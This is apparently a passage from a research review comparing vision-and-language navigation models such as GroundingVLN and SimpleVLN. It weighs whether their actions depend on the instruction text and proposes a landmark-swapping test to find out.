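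The two approaches may also work together. *NavGPT-3* (2026) reports that increasing its training mixture from 1.70 million to 19.28 million records raised R2R-CE success from 62.6% to 74.3% in a 4-billion-parameter model. The last step, from 11.57 million to 19.28 million records, added visual grounding data and raised success by 5.1 points. As the paper notes, each step changed both the amount and the kind of data, so the results can't show how much either contributed.

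*GuidedNav* (2026) uses a better control to test its method of guiding a navigator's attention. It starts both versions from the same checkpoint and gives the comparison model another round of training on R2R and RxR without the guidance. A similar test of GroundingVLN would keep its cameras, planner and GEAR training, then compare adding ScaleVLN routes with landmark coordinates to adding the same routes without them.

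### Neither system faced a changed instruction

Neither Li et al. nor Hong et al. reports any instruction interventions, so their results don't directly show how much either navigator's actions depend on the text. Sun et al. did not test either navigator on NavBind, where StreamVLN favoured the instructed branch for both endings in 80% of contexts and JanusVLN did so in 73%.

The best indirect evidence for GroundingVLN comes from training it only on R2R and testing it on RxR-CE. It succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 39.8% for AwareVLN, the next-best navigator in that test. Habits learned from R2R's short, direct routes should be much less useful on RxR-CE. Splitting the text into subtasks may help because it turns a long RxR instruction into several short ones. But the depth camera, planner and newer pretrained model also carry over to RxR, and Li and colleagues did not repeat their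 ablations there.

SimpleVLN would be a useful comparison because Hong and colleagues list it at 50.3% on RxR-CE after training on R2R alone. However, that row has the same success rate, SPL and nDTW as a different pretrained model in their main results, so it may contain a copying error.

Li and colleagues also checked 100 episodes by hand and found that GroundingVLN chose the correct action nearly twice as often when it had pointed to the right landmarks. This is consistent with the landmarks guiding its actions, but a clear, uncluttered view could also make both the pointing and the action easier.

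GroundingVLN is unusually well suited to an instruction intervention because its intermediate steps are visible. At a fork, an experimenter could change "the door by the piano" to "the door by the desk" and record the landmark coordinates and the pixel goal. If neither changes, the model has probably missed the new word. If the coordinates move to the desk but the goal stays at the piano door, the model has located the right landmark but not used it to choose where to go, much like the robot arms that Jiang and colleagues tested. SimpleVLN has no landmark coordinates, but the same test would show whether it changes doors.
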